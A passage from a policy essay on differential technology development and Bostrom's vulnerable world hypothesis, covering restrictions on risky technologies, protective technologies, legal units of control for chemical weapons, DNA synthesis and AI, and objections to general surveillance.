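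This is a strong argument against trying to list the black balls of the next century. It's weaker against differential development, which only requires people to recognize a dangerous line of research at some point before it succeeds. Nobody could have foreseen the atomic bomb in 1900, but Szilard could by 1933, twelve years before the first one was built. Deutsch also accepts predictions that follow from good explanations, such as the prediction that people will go on changing the atmosphere.

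Sandberg thinks useful predictions are easiest in three situations:

1. The risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so people could tell that nuclear weapons would be unusually destructive before anyone built them.
2. The technology improves gradually. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that people will eventually find it almost impossible to keep their genomes private.
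3. The technology spreads slowly or unevenly, so people can observe its effects in some places first. This happened with cars, and it gave engineers time to make them safer.

The first situation is the most useful for avoiding catastrophes, because in the others people learn from harm or from earlier versions. Ufimtsev's work doesn't fit any of these situations very well, and neither would a discovery like "easy nukes" that proved dangerous as soon as somebody made it. Rough clues are therefore enough to justify the policy for some hazards, but they don't ensure that people will notice the worst one.

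Deutsch makes another objection to Bostrom's urn, that each white ball reduces the number of black ones. He thinks people can cope better with dangers the more they know, and that fundamental science is especially useful because it can help with dangers nobody has thought of. He says many civilizations have died because they lacked a little knowledge, such as of hygiene or irrigation, and none have died from creating too much scientific knowledge. He therefore wants people to develop countermeasures faster, and thinks drawing balls more slowly would itself lead to disaster.

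This history is relevant, but it comes from civilizations that couldn't have built a nuclear weapon or engineered a virus. Some white balls also make black ones easier to reach, as nuclear physics would in the "easy nukes" scenario. Still, as Deutsch points out, slowing a broad area of science may leave people less protected against hazards that nobody has listed, and the table above doesn't include that loss.

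### Slowing one thing and not another

Sandberg reviews attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons. He finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide on the restriction and enforce it. For example, bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have succeeded because there was little demand for it. Restrictions tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, or when many parties are involved. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but software was too easy to copy and send abroad.

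Sandberg also notes that none of the bans he considers was completely effective. An imperfect restriction can still delay a dangerous invention, although its gaps would be a serious objection to a policy of preventing the invention forever. When the United States restricted federal funding for research on human embryos in 1996, private companies and some states kept funding stem cell research. Research continued with less money, which is roughly the aim of a policy of delay, although in this case the restriction held back medical research.

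A restriction can also slow law-abiding researchers more than people who ignore the law. Sandberg thinks research and commerce are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves, because most researchers want to obey the law and need grants. Decades of laws against recreational drugs have greatly reduced scientific research on them, while criminals have kept making and selling them and have invented new ones. If open research provides the protection against a hazard and people who ignore the law create the hazard, a ban could have the effect in the last row of the table.

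Sandberg's findings are least encouraging about dangers like those in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Bans fail to stop weapons that small groups can make cheaply, and Sandberg expects somebody to develop one eventually if such weapons are possible. It is easier to keep delaying a technology that needs a large factory.

Another option is to allow a technology but limit how fast its use grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses this with an economic model in which slower growth gives a regulator time to learn whether a technology is harmful. Slower growth can also give people time to make the technology safe, for example by writing new laws or developing vaccines. The model can include this by letting a harmful technology become harmless at a rate that falls, or at least does not rise, as its use spreads. For example, if people have a 10 per cent chance each year of solving the problem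 while the technology is rare and a 3 per cent chance once it is everywhere, their chance of solving it within ten years is 65 per cent if the technology stays rare and 26 per cent if it is everywhere from the start.

*Technology Speed Limits* finds that the best rule adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. This is a good response to Collingridge's dilemma because it keeps a technology easy to change while people learn about it. But the result is theoretical and assumes that the regulator can control the scale of use. An adaptive limit also helps much less with a weapon that could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone uses it.

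### Three kinds of protection

It may be easier to speed up a protective technology than to slow down a dangerous one. If ten funders consider a project independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of paying for it, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. This makes a dangerous project hard to block, for the same reason that stopping one inventor is rarely enough, but it also means that a protective project can be funded even when most funders fail to see its value. Sandberg makes this argument without the figures. The argument holds only for projects that one funder can afford.

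In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues try to turn Bostrom's principle into practical guidance for governments and funders. They define risk-increasing technologies as those that do gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe, and they distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk. The last column of this table is an inference from their definitions.

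| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Example | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Capturing carbon dioxide at a coal power station | Owners of the risky technology |
| Defensive | Leaves the technology as it is but reduces the danger from it | A vaccine against an engineered virus | People at risk, or their governments |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Users of the risky technology |

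The boundaries between categories such as defensive and safety technologies depend on what one counts as a single technology. Sandberg classifies seat belts as defensive because they leave the basic technology of the car unchanged, but someone who considered the belts part of the car would call them a safety technology.

Who has to adopt a technology matters more. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented the locks, that installation lagged for many years and that the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. A defensive technology, by contrast, doesn't need the cooperation of whoever controls the danger, which is a large advantage when that person is an attacker.

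Solar power is the best evidence that people can speed up a chosen technology. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number sold has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would cut the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). Anyone who buys early panels while they are still too expensive helps make later ones cheaper, which increases sales and lowers prices further. Sandbrink and colleagues think the general approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread, and solar power supports this view. A good substitute makes it cheaper to change course late, which weakens one half of Collingridge's dilemma.

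Still, solar panels had an unusual advantage because they produce electricity, which people already buy. Protection against a rare catastrophe may have no customers until it is too late to prevent the damage.

With encryption, people saw the hazard coming. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used codes. Nobody had such a machine, so cryptographers had time to design replacements, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for them in 2024. But the replacements have to be in use well before the machine exists, because somebody can record secret messages now and decrypt them later. If a company needs eight years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for ten years after that, it has to start 18 years before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break the old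 codes.

Sandberg's examples from biology include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help suppliers notice if a customer is trying to obtain part of a dangerous virus. He says screening has to do more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens, and that small machines for making DNA in one's own laboratory will need new safeguards too. This suggests a middle course for the enabling technologies that Bostrom wants researchers to think twice about. People could add safeguards to DNA synthesis, for example, without delaying all the work that depends on it.

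Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that people can sometimes predict a technology's effects and sometimes influence its timing. They present their approach as one way of generating options, which governments should then weigh against other concerns. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, renames the approach but makes much the same claim. The claim is modest enough to be hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify how often people can do either.

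### Who would pay for protection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He recommends speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software. He particularly favours defences that people can use without giving more power to a central authority. Here he differs sharply from Bostrom, who thinks some vulnerabilities would require mass surveillance or strong global governance.

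Buterin's main proposal is to speed up defences, but he would also delay a dangerous technology in an emergency. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that if artificial intelligence advances too fast for defences to keep up, developers and users could be made legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he suggested having the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

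One difficulty is that defences can help attackers. A country with an effective missile shield has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to strike first. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could build technologies that work only when someone is using them for defence. That would be very hard for most weapons, though easy for a flood barrier.

Nielsen also objects that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make markets favour protective technologies. He doesn't want collective safety to depend entirely on altruism. But much of safety is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets provide too little of it. For example, an air filter that stops infections might cost the owner of a building $100 a year, save the owner $60 in sick leave and save everyone else in town a total of $90. The filter is worth $150 to the town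 as a whole, but the owner would lose $40 by buying it.

A subsidy of a little over $40 would solve this particular problem. Nielsen also mentions taxing technologies that harm other people, perhaps including dangerous AI. He recognizes that such a tax is harder to set for future harms than for present ones. It is hardest to set for black balls, because nobody can observe the damage before setting the tax and no company could pay for it afterwards.

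When Nielsen made this criticism in December 2023, he acknowledged that Buterin was already working on ways to fund public goods. The 2025 essay describes one, deep funding, which divides money among the projects that a piece of work depends on. People judge how much credit each project deserves in a sample of cases, and the system uses these judgments to choose among AI models that estimate the rest. This could help pay for widely used software that nobody owns. But Nielsen's objection mostly still stands, because deep funding doesn't determine where enough money would come from, or give a company making large profits from a risky technology a reason to slow down.

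### Laser isotope separation

Laser enrichment of uranium is a relatively good candidate for delay. People recognized the danger early because the features that make the technique attractive, smaller plants and lower energy use, also make it hazardous. Delaying it would hardly affect any protective technology, and centrifuges already enrich uranium for power stations. But it is less clear whether anyone can delay it for long enough.

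The US government classified one version of laser enrichment, called SILEX, in 2001. Sandberg thinks such secrecy has generally kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced later work based on them. But the government has also allowed companies to develop SILEX. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina, but the companies never built it. In 2025 the developer tested the process on a large scale and applied for a licence for another plant, in Kentucky. Other countries have tried laser enrichment too, and South Korea and Iran did small experiments without telling international inspectors at the time.

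Laser enrichment has therefore arrived slowly, but cheap centrifuges and weak demand for enriched uranium may have delayed it more than any policy did. Bostrom assumed in 2019 that its benefit would be slightly cheaper nuclear energy, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and other countries have also wanted to stop depending on Russian enrichment. They could do that by building more centrifuges, so Bostrom's advice may still be right, but it has become harder to follow.

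What people do with the delay also matters. In the earlier formula, the protection here would be a reliable way to detect a small, hidden enrichment plant. Bostrom recommends technologies for finding secret weapons programmes. If nobody develops them, delaying laser enrichment for another ten years will give ten safer years and leave the same problem at the end.

### Disease surveillance

Bostrom would speed up the development of more efficient ways to monitor disease outbreaks, and the case for this is strong. If the number of infections doubles every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days sooner lets people respond when there are an eighth as many cases. Monitoring also works against natural diseases, so people benefit even if nobody releases an engineered virus. Health agencies don't have to predict which virus comes next if they can detect unfamiliar ones, for example by reading all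 the genetic material in a sewage sample.

Detecting a disease early protects people only if they can then do something, such as produce a vaccine or isolate patients. Other countries may also punish the country that detects a disease first. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments quickly banned travellers from the region. This is an acute case of Nielsen's problem, since the warning helped the whole world while the travel bans harmed the countries that gave it. Paying countries for prompt reports would be one remedy.

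Disease surveillance is also too broad a category to promote as a whole. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development started DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals and study which ones might threaten people. Supporters hoped it would help prevent pandemics. Critics worried that a published list of the most dangerous viruses would help someone start one, and that collecting the viruses could cause accidental infections. The agency closed the programme in 2023. Testing sewage for outbreaks poses much less of either risk, because it looks for viruses already infecting people.

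## What treaties and laws treat as the unit of control

A government that pays for sewage testing but not for virus hunting has divided disease surveillance by activity. It could instead have divided it by who does the work, or by which viruses they look for. Anyone who writes a law or treaty must similarly choose what the rule applies to, which is its unit of control. Each kind of unit works only if people can separate certain things from one another.

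| Unit of control | Example | What people must be able to separate | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed item | A list of banned drugs | One substance from its close relatives | Chemists make a relative that isn't on the list |
| Product | A licence to sell a particular pesticide | One product's effects from those of everything else in use | Two approved products do harm together |
| Purpose | A ban on carrying a knife in order to hurt someone | Harmful uses from useful ones | Nobody can see what the owner intends |
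| Capability | A top speed for the motor of an electric bicycle | What a thing can do from what its user might add to it | The owner changes the software |
| Actor | A licence to buy explosives | People who can be trusted from people who can't | A licensed buyer does the harm |

British drug law shows why legislators sometimes change units. For decades it mostly banned drugs by name or by chemical family, and chemists responded by selling slightly different molecules as "legal highs". In 2016 Parliament made the unit a capability instead, banning the supply of almost any substance that can affect the mind, with exemptions for things such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. The next year, two prosecutions over laughing gas collapsed because doctors also use the gas, so it seemed to count as an exempt medicine. An appeal court later rejected that argument, but in 2023 the government added laughing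 gas to the list of controlled drugs, which let the police act against people who merely possessed it.

Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the rules depend heavily on which country is involved. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. This avoids arguments about which bomb designs are too dangerous, but the treaty can't bind countries that stay outside it, as India, Pakistan and Israel have done.

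Rules about individual people have a similar weakness, because a trusted person can become dangerous. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, though, a licensing system would have approved the attacker.

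### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose and partly by design. A chemical is toxic under the treaty if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Munitions specially designed to release toxic chemicals also count as weapons.

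Chlorine shows why the treaty needs this definition. Waterworks everywhere use it to disinfect water, and a treaty that banned it by name would have stopped them. But international investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The treaty treats chlorine as a weapon when it is used this way, but not when it is used to disinfect water.

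The condition about quantities gives inspectors something to measure, since they can't measure intent. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. A pen manufacturer that needs two tonnes a year would find it hard to justify storing forty.

The treaty's second unit is the listed item. An annex lists chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection, in three schedules. Schedule 1 has chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin, and no country may hold more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 has chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Schedule 2 falls between them. The annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, and chlorine isn't on any of them.

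Inspectors can catch more weapons shipments by combining a list of chemicals with a rule about purpose than by using either alone. In a hypothetical year, 20 shipments of chemicals are meant for weapons, and 12 of them contain a listed chemical. Inspectors who use only the list catch those 12. A rule about purpose covers all 20, but if inspectors can prove a harmful purpose in only a quarter of cases, they catch 5. If they use the list first and then look for evidence of purpose in the other 8 shipments, they catch 2 more, for a total of 14.

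In 2018 attackers used a Novichok, a kind of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Novichoks weren't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time, but they still counted as chemical weapons because the attackers intended to poison someone. The treaty's members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first change to the schedules in the treaty's history. The ban had therefore covered Novichoks for over twenty years before the system of declarations and inspections did.

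Purposes can also be hard to define. In 2002 Russian forces ended a Moscow theatre siege by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, and more than 120 hostages died. For years it was unclear whether this counted as law enforcement, which the treaty permits. In 2021 a majority of the treaty's members voted, over Russian opposition, that spraying such chemicals is not consistent with law enforcement, thereby narrowing a purpose by naming a class of chemicals and a way of using them.

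All the chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared had been destroyed by 2023, an impressive result for a treaty that defines these weapons by their intended purpose, which inspectors can't observe directly. However, this doesn't include undeclared weapons, and inspectors never accepted that the Syrian government had declared everything it had.

### Synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have moved from screening for pathogens and toxins by name towards screening for what a sequence does. US guidance from 2010 advised them to compare each order with the genetic sequences of those on a list. If the closest match was on the list, staff were to review the order and check the customer.

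This method treats danger as a property of the whole organism, so it can be too strict or too lax. A dangerous bacterium has many genes for ordinary tasks, such as digesting sugar, that are no more dangerous than the same genes in a harmless one. The list can also leave out organisms that matter. A few years after the guidance appeared, Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox wasn't listed, but critics worried that the work would show people how to make smallpox.

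Revised American guidance in 2023 asked companies to look for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it comes from. Function would be a better unit of control than the organism if people could infer it from a gene's sequence, but nobody knows what many genes do. Some genes contribute to disease only in combination with other genes or only in certain hosts, so their function doesn't depend on the gene alone. A gene that helps a bacterium cling to the gut may be useful to both pathogens and harmless gut bacteria.

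A functional rule also tends to create more work than a list. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. A list might flag 1,000 orders and catch 6 of the dangerous ones, while a functional test flags 3,000 and catches 9. If each flagged order takes half an hour to review, the company spends an extra 1,000 hours to catch 3 more. That is worthwhile if one of the three could start a pandemic, but a company whose competitors skip the functional test may not think so.

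Controls based on function also have a loophole, because two quite different sequences can do the same job. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported using AI tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins. Some screening software missed many of the rewritten sequences, but caught most of them after developers updated it. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

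As of 2026, the shift from controlling listed items to controlling by function is incomplete. Screening still usually starts from lists, and the standards for companies vary between countries and are often voluntary.

### Artificial intelligence

The European Union's AI Act uses several units of control. It regulates some systems by their intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, but its rules for the most powerful AI apply to the model. A model is roughly the trained program that a company can build many different products on. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's provider must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

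The number of operations used in training stands in for a model's capability because people can count operations before they know what the model can do. A model trained with slightly fewer operations might be more capable if its developers trained it better. The EU AI Act allows for this by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and companies can argue that a model above it doesn't pose such risk.

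A rule about models also requires a way to count them. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. But people can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that. A small modification could therefore make a model much more dangerous without creating a new model under the guidelines, while a harmless modification would create one if it used enough computation.

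Several AI developers use capability more directly. Their published policies describe dangerous levels of ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards they intend to apply when a model reaches those levels. This seems closer to what people are worried about. However, a capability in the ordinary sense is something an actor can do with the necessary skill and materials, and a model by itself can't grow a virus. The laboratory trial of novices measured what people could do with AI, which is different from how a model scores on a test. Testers can also underestimate a model because users later find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

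A third possible unit is the release, meaning a model offered to particular customers with particular safeguards. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names with different safeguards. This would count as one item under a rule about models but two under a rule about releases. It could count as one or two under a rule about capabilities, depending on whether testers leave the safeguards on.

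Suppose a model gives useful answers to 60 per cent of a set of dangerous questions without safeguards and 2 per cent with them. The 2 per cent figure is the better guide to what an ordinary customer can do, but the 60 per cent figure matters if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards. A regulator has reason to want both figures, but would get only one if it always assessed the same unit, whether the model alone or the model with its safeguards.

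### Whether "technology" is the right target

None of these rules covers technology in general. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) that "technology" is a poor target for regulation, because the reasons for regulating, such as protecting health or keeping markets fair, apply whether or not a technology causes the problem. She sees change as the special difficulty, since new inventions alter what people do and rules written for older circumstances may no longer fit.

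An earlier article of hers, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, gives a simple example. Killing someone with a newly designed device is murder, just as it is with bare hands. The traffic rules that applied to earlier models of an Australian car also apply to the latest one. Most new technologies therefore don't require the law to change. Her *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007) lists legal problems that technology has raised, including electronic commerce in contract law, organ transplants in property law and hacking in criminal law. It is hard to see how a single law of technology could usefully cover all three.

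Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation, recommends that regulators start with the problem, work out the chain of causes that leads to it, and then get companies to break that chain. With leaded petrol, an additive reached children's brains through exhaust fumes, and governments broke the chain by banning the additive. A regulator who starts from the problem may therefore still end up with a list of things to control, but they will be things that matter to the problem.

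Murder law protects less well against catastrophes than against ordinary killings, because it works mainly by punishing killers and deterring others. Neither helps much against an attacker who is willing to die, or after an attack that nobody survives to prosecute. Governments therefore restrict plutonium before anyone has used it to cause harm, and they have to name plutonium to do so. Bennett Moses's argument is a good reason not to regulate things merely because they are new, but it doesn't show that a law should never name a particular thing.

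*Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) gives a different reason for restraint, which is that the less settled a technology is, the harder it is to regulate. It argues that regulators should probably do less about technologies that haven't yet taken a definite form. That is sensible if an early mistake in regulation would do a lot of harm and an early accident would do little, but it would be poor advice about a technology that could cause a disaster on first use. For AI, *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) recommends a compromise in which governments keep their rules for particular applications and also consider how, when and why those applications change society.

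### The case for lists

Lists are easier to follow and enforce than rules based on purposes or capabilities, though they look cruder. A speed limit has the same advantages over a law against driving too fast for the conditions. Such a law is closer to what people want, since 60 miles an hour may be safe on a dry morning and reckless in fog. But a driver can read a speed limit from a sign, a camera can check it, and lawyers rarely have to argue about it in court.

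When a treaty or law lists dangerous materials, companies know in advance what they have to declare. Customs officers can test a barrel for sarin, but they can't test for what its owner intends to do with it. Officials also have less discretion, so it is harder for them to favour a friend or harass an opponent. A list gives inspectors a reason to look at some things and leave others alone. This matters between rival states because, as Vaynman and Volpe found, they tend to refuse inspections that would reveal too much.

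A list can cover only dangers that somebody has already recognized, and revising it can be slow. The Montreal Protocol's original lists covered CFCs but not the HFCs that replaced them. An attacker can also get ideas from a precise list of dangers.

Whether lists are good enough therefore depends on how fast new hazards appear and how much harm each does before someone lists it. If new variants of a drug appear every month and each harms a few people, a list that takes a year to revise is tolerable, but the same delay could be fatal with engineered viruses. In most of the cases above, a broad definition by purpose or function, with a list inside it for routine checks, works better than either alone, though someone must still have thought of that kind of hazard beforehand.

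### Bostrom's case for general measures

Bostrom's argument for general measures starts from the possibility that nobody has yet thought of the worst hazard. He reviews the more specific responses to a dangerous invention and finds that each leaves large gaps.

- People could try to stop the information from spreading, but others may discover it independently.
- They could restrict materials and equipment. Bostrom thinks this is a great way to reduce some threats, but it fails if the ingredients are already everywhere.
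- They could make it more likely that attackers get caught. That won't deter everyone, even if capture is certain.
- They could be more cautious and assess risks more carefully. But one careful actor can't stop the others, and an assessment achieves nothing unless it leads to some further measure.

These measures also have a unit of control, which may be a piece of information, a material, an offender or a project. Bostrom objects that any such unit will be the wrong one for some possible black ball. That leaves watching for preparations of every kind and stepping in before anyone can finish. He therefore concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance would give civilization general protection. Different scenarios call for different combinations of the two.

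| Scenario | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Essential | Needed if some states won't police their own people |
| Safe first strike | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Worse global warming | Ordinary enforcement is enough, because emissions take time to build up | Needed to stop states from leaving the effort to others |

Preventing the release of an engineered virus that could kill billions after one release might require both close surveillance of citizens and global governance. A single country that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom compares such a country, even if otherwise well governed, to a failed state that harbours pirates.

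He also thinks it would be risky to wait for the danger to become obvious. A laboratory might publish a paper one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction, leaving hours or days to respond. A surveillance system of the kind he describes would take many years to build, and agreements between states are no faster. The superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but after decades of effort they had only reduced it somewhat. One option he considers is building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He accepts that a future tyrant could then switch it on, and suggests designing it so that several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use it.

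Bostrom says that these measures would protect against many dangers, and that this is a considerable reason to favour them. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis. He says almost nothing about the arguments against the measures, partly because he thinks those arguments are already well known. He does not say whether the measures are justified overall, although readers often take him to be recommending them.

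Bostrom also supports more modest measures, and suggests it might be prudent to start with them. Laboratories could run background checks on staff who do certain kinds of work. Suppliers could check their customers more carefully. Governments could require a licence for amateur biology, improve protection for whistleblowers and strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it. Most of these measures take the actor as the unit of control, and they work best early on, when only a few people with special training and equipment could do the harm. Closer screening of laboratory staff could give several years of protection before a dangerous technique became easy enough for everyone else. Bostrom warns that such protection is partial and may be temporary.

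Modest measures also weaken the case for drastic ones. Suppose, using invented figures again, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a devastating attack this century, and that general surveillance would prevent half of such attacks but bring a 4 per cent chance of a lasting tyranny that is just as bad. Surveillance removes 5 percentage points of risk and adds 4, so it is narrowly worthwhile. If targeted measures first cut the risk of an attack to 6 per cent, surveillance removes only 3 points and still adds 4. Bostrom could reply that the remaining attacks would be the ones nobody had foreseen, and that surveillance might prevent more than half of those. That's possible, but nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers.

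### Objections to general measures

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) thinks Bostrom was wrong to leave out the disadvantages of more government. Scholars have written a great deal about both its benefits and its problems. Hanson says that anyone who looks to the far future for unnoticed benefits should also look there for unnoticed problems.

He also doubts that the danger from small groups is growing. He hadn't seen a data series showing that guns, germs, aircraft or computers let a few people do more and more damage, though many people claim they do. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people than somebody could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, whose index of weapons' lethality rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. When Sandberg divided the index by cost, a Kalashnikov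 rifle and a nuclear weapon came out about equal. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is useful evidence against the claim that the world is already becoming steadily more vulnerable. It has some gaps. For example, a reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build. More importantly, "easy nukes" would be a sudden discovery after a long period of little change, so they wouldn't appear in the data as a trend, and Bostrom didn't claim that the trend exists. Hanson's evidence therefore counts more against the claim that the danger is visibly rising than against the hypothesis itself.

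Hanson's next objection is harder to answer. Rules designed for an extreme situation tend to work badly in ordinary ones, which is why lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. The unlikely disasters that more government would prevent have to be weighed against those it would cause, and people are not good at comparing the two. He adds that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing policymakers' response to fears about nanotechnology. He wants people to get better at governing before expanding it, so that more of it would do more good and less harm.

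Other critics doubt that a government with the power to prevent a catastrophe would use it that way. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet most countries pay them because farmers are well organized and everyone else is focused on other things. A state that could watch everyone might use that power mainly to protect itself. Surveillance may also be unnecessary, since very cheap vaccines or masks could stop an engineered virus.

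The point about vaccines is partly a matter of definition. If masks and vaccines were good enough to save civilization, the virus wouldn't be a type 1 vulnerability, which by definition makes devastation extremely likely without changes to policing, governance or motives. But this reply weakens Bostrom's argument, because it makes surveillance nearly indispensable by assuming that everything else has failed, and leaves open how often that would happen. The point about farm subsidies doesn't depend on definitions. Bostrom says "effective" global governance would trivially solve the safe first strike problem by ordering states to dismantle their weapons, but much of the difficulty is in making governance effective and keeping it focused on the right problem.

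Bostrom counts institutional designs and ways of organizing people as technologies, so a worldwide system of preventive policing would itself be a technology. As with any other, nobody could be sure beforehand how beneficial or harmful it would be. Its uses would be hard to separate, since a system that can find a bomb-maker can also find a dissident. It would also interact with other technologies. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on how well modern states can tax, conscript and persuade their citizens. Better tools of control could therefore make a safe first strike more likely even while making lone attackers less dangerous.

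Stronger policing or global governance may still be worthwhile, but neither avoids the problem of entanglement. Either would itself be a very large invention, so a society that adopts it because it can't judge inventions individually is still relying on such a judgment.

### Von Neumann's small decisions

Von Neumann had also argued that people couldn't deal with dangerous technologies individually, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He reasoned partly that the industrial revolution had stayed tolerably safe because people could always spread its effects over a larger area or political unit. By 1955 he thought they were running out of room, since the effects of some technologies now spanned the Earth, and that they would no longer be able to absorb faster progress by expanding.

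Von Neumann expected that people would have to develop new political forms, but he advised against taking any current proposal for reform too seriously. He thought experience showed that nobody could predict how technology would transform politics, and that most first guesses about it were wrong. He wrote that "there is no cure" for progress, and saw only day-to-day or year-to-year measures, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and named only the qualities that people would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

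The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention fits this advice fairly well. Its members wrote a broad ban, added Novichoks after an attack and clarified the exception for law enforcement after another disaster. The European Commission can similarly change the AI Act's threshold as models improve, so neither the treaty nor the Act required anyone to foresee every hazard at the start.

Getting every decision correct is hard, however. If people make 100 decisions and have a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that they get them all right is only 37 per cent. This needn't matter if they can fix their mistakes. If only 5 of the 100 decisions are irreversible, the chance of getting those 5 right is 95 per cent. Small decisions are therefore a reasonable way to manage hazards that give some warning, but a bad way to manage a hazard that destroys a civilization at the first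 mistake.

Bostrom's worry about timing applies here because von Neumann's method depends on having another year in which to do better. Von Neumann saw that speed was a problem and asked whether people could adjust fast enough. His most hopeful answer was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed able to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble".
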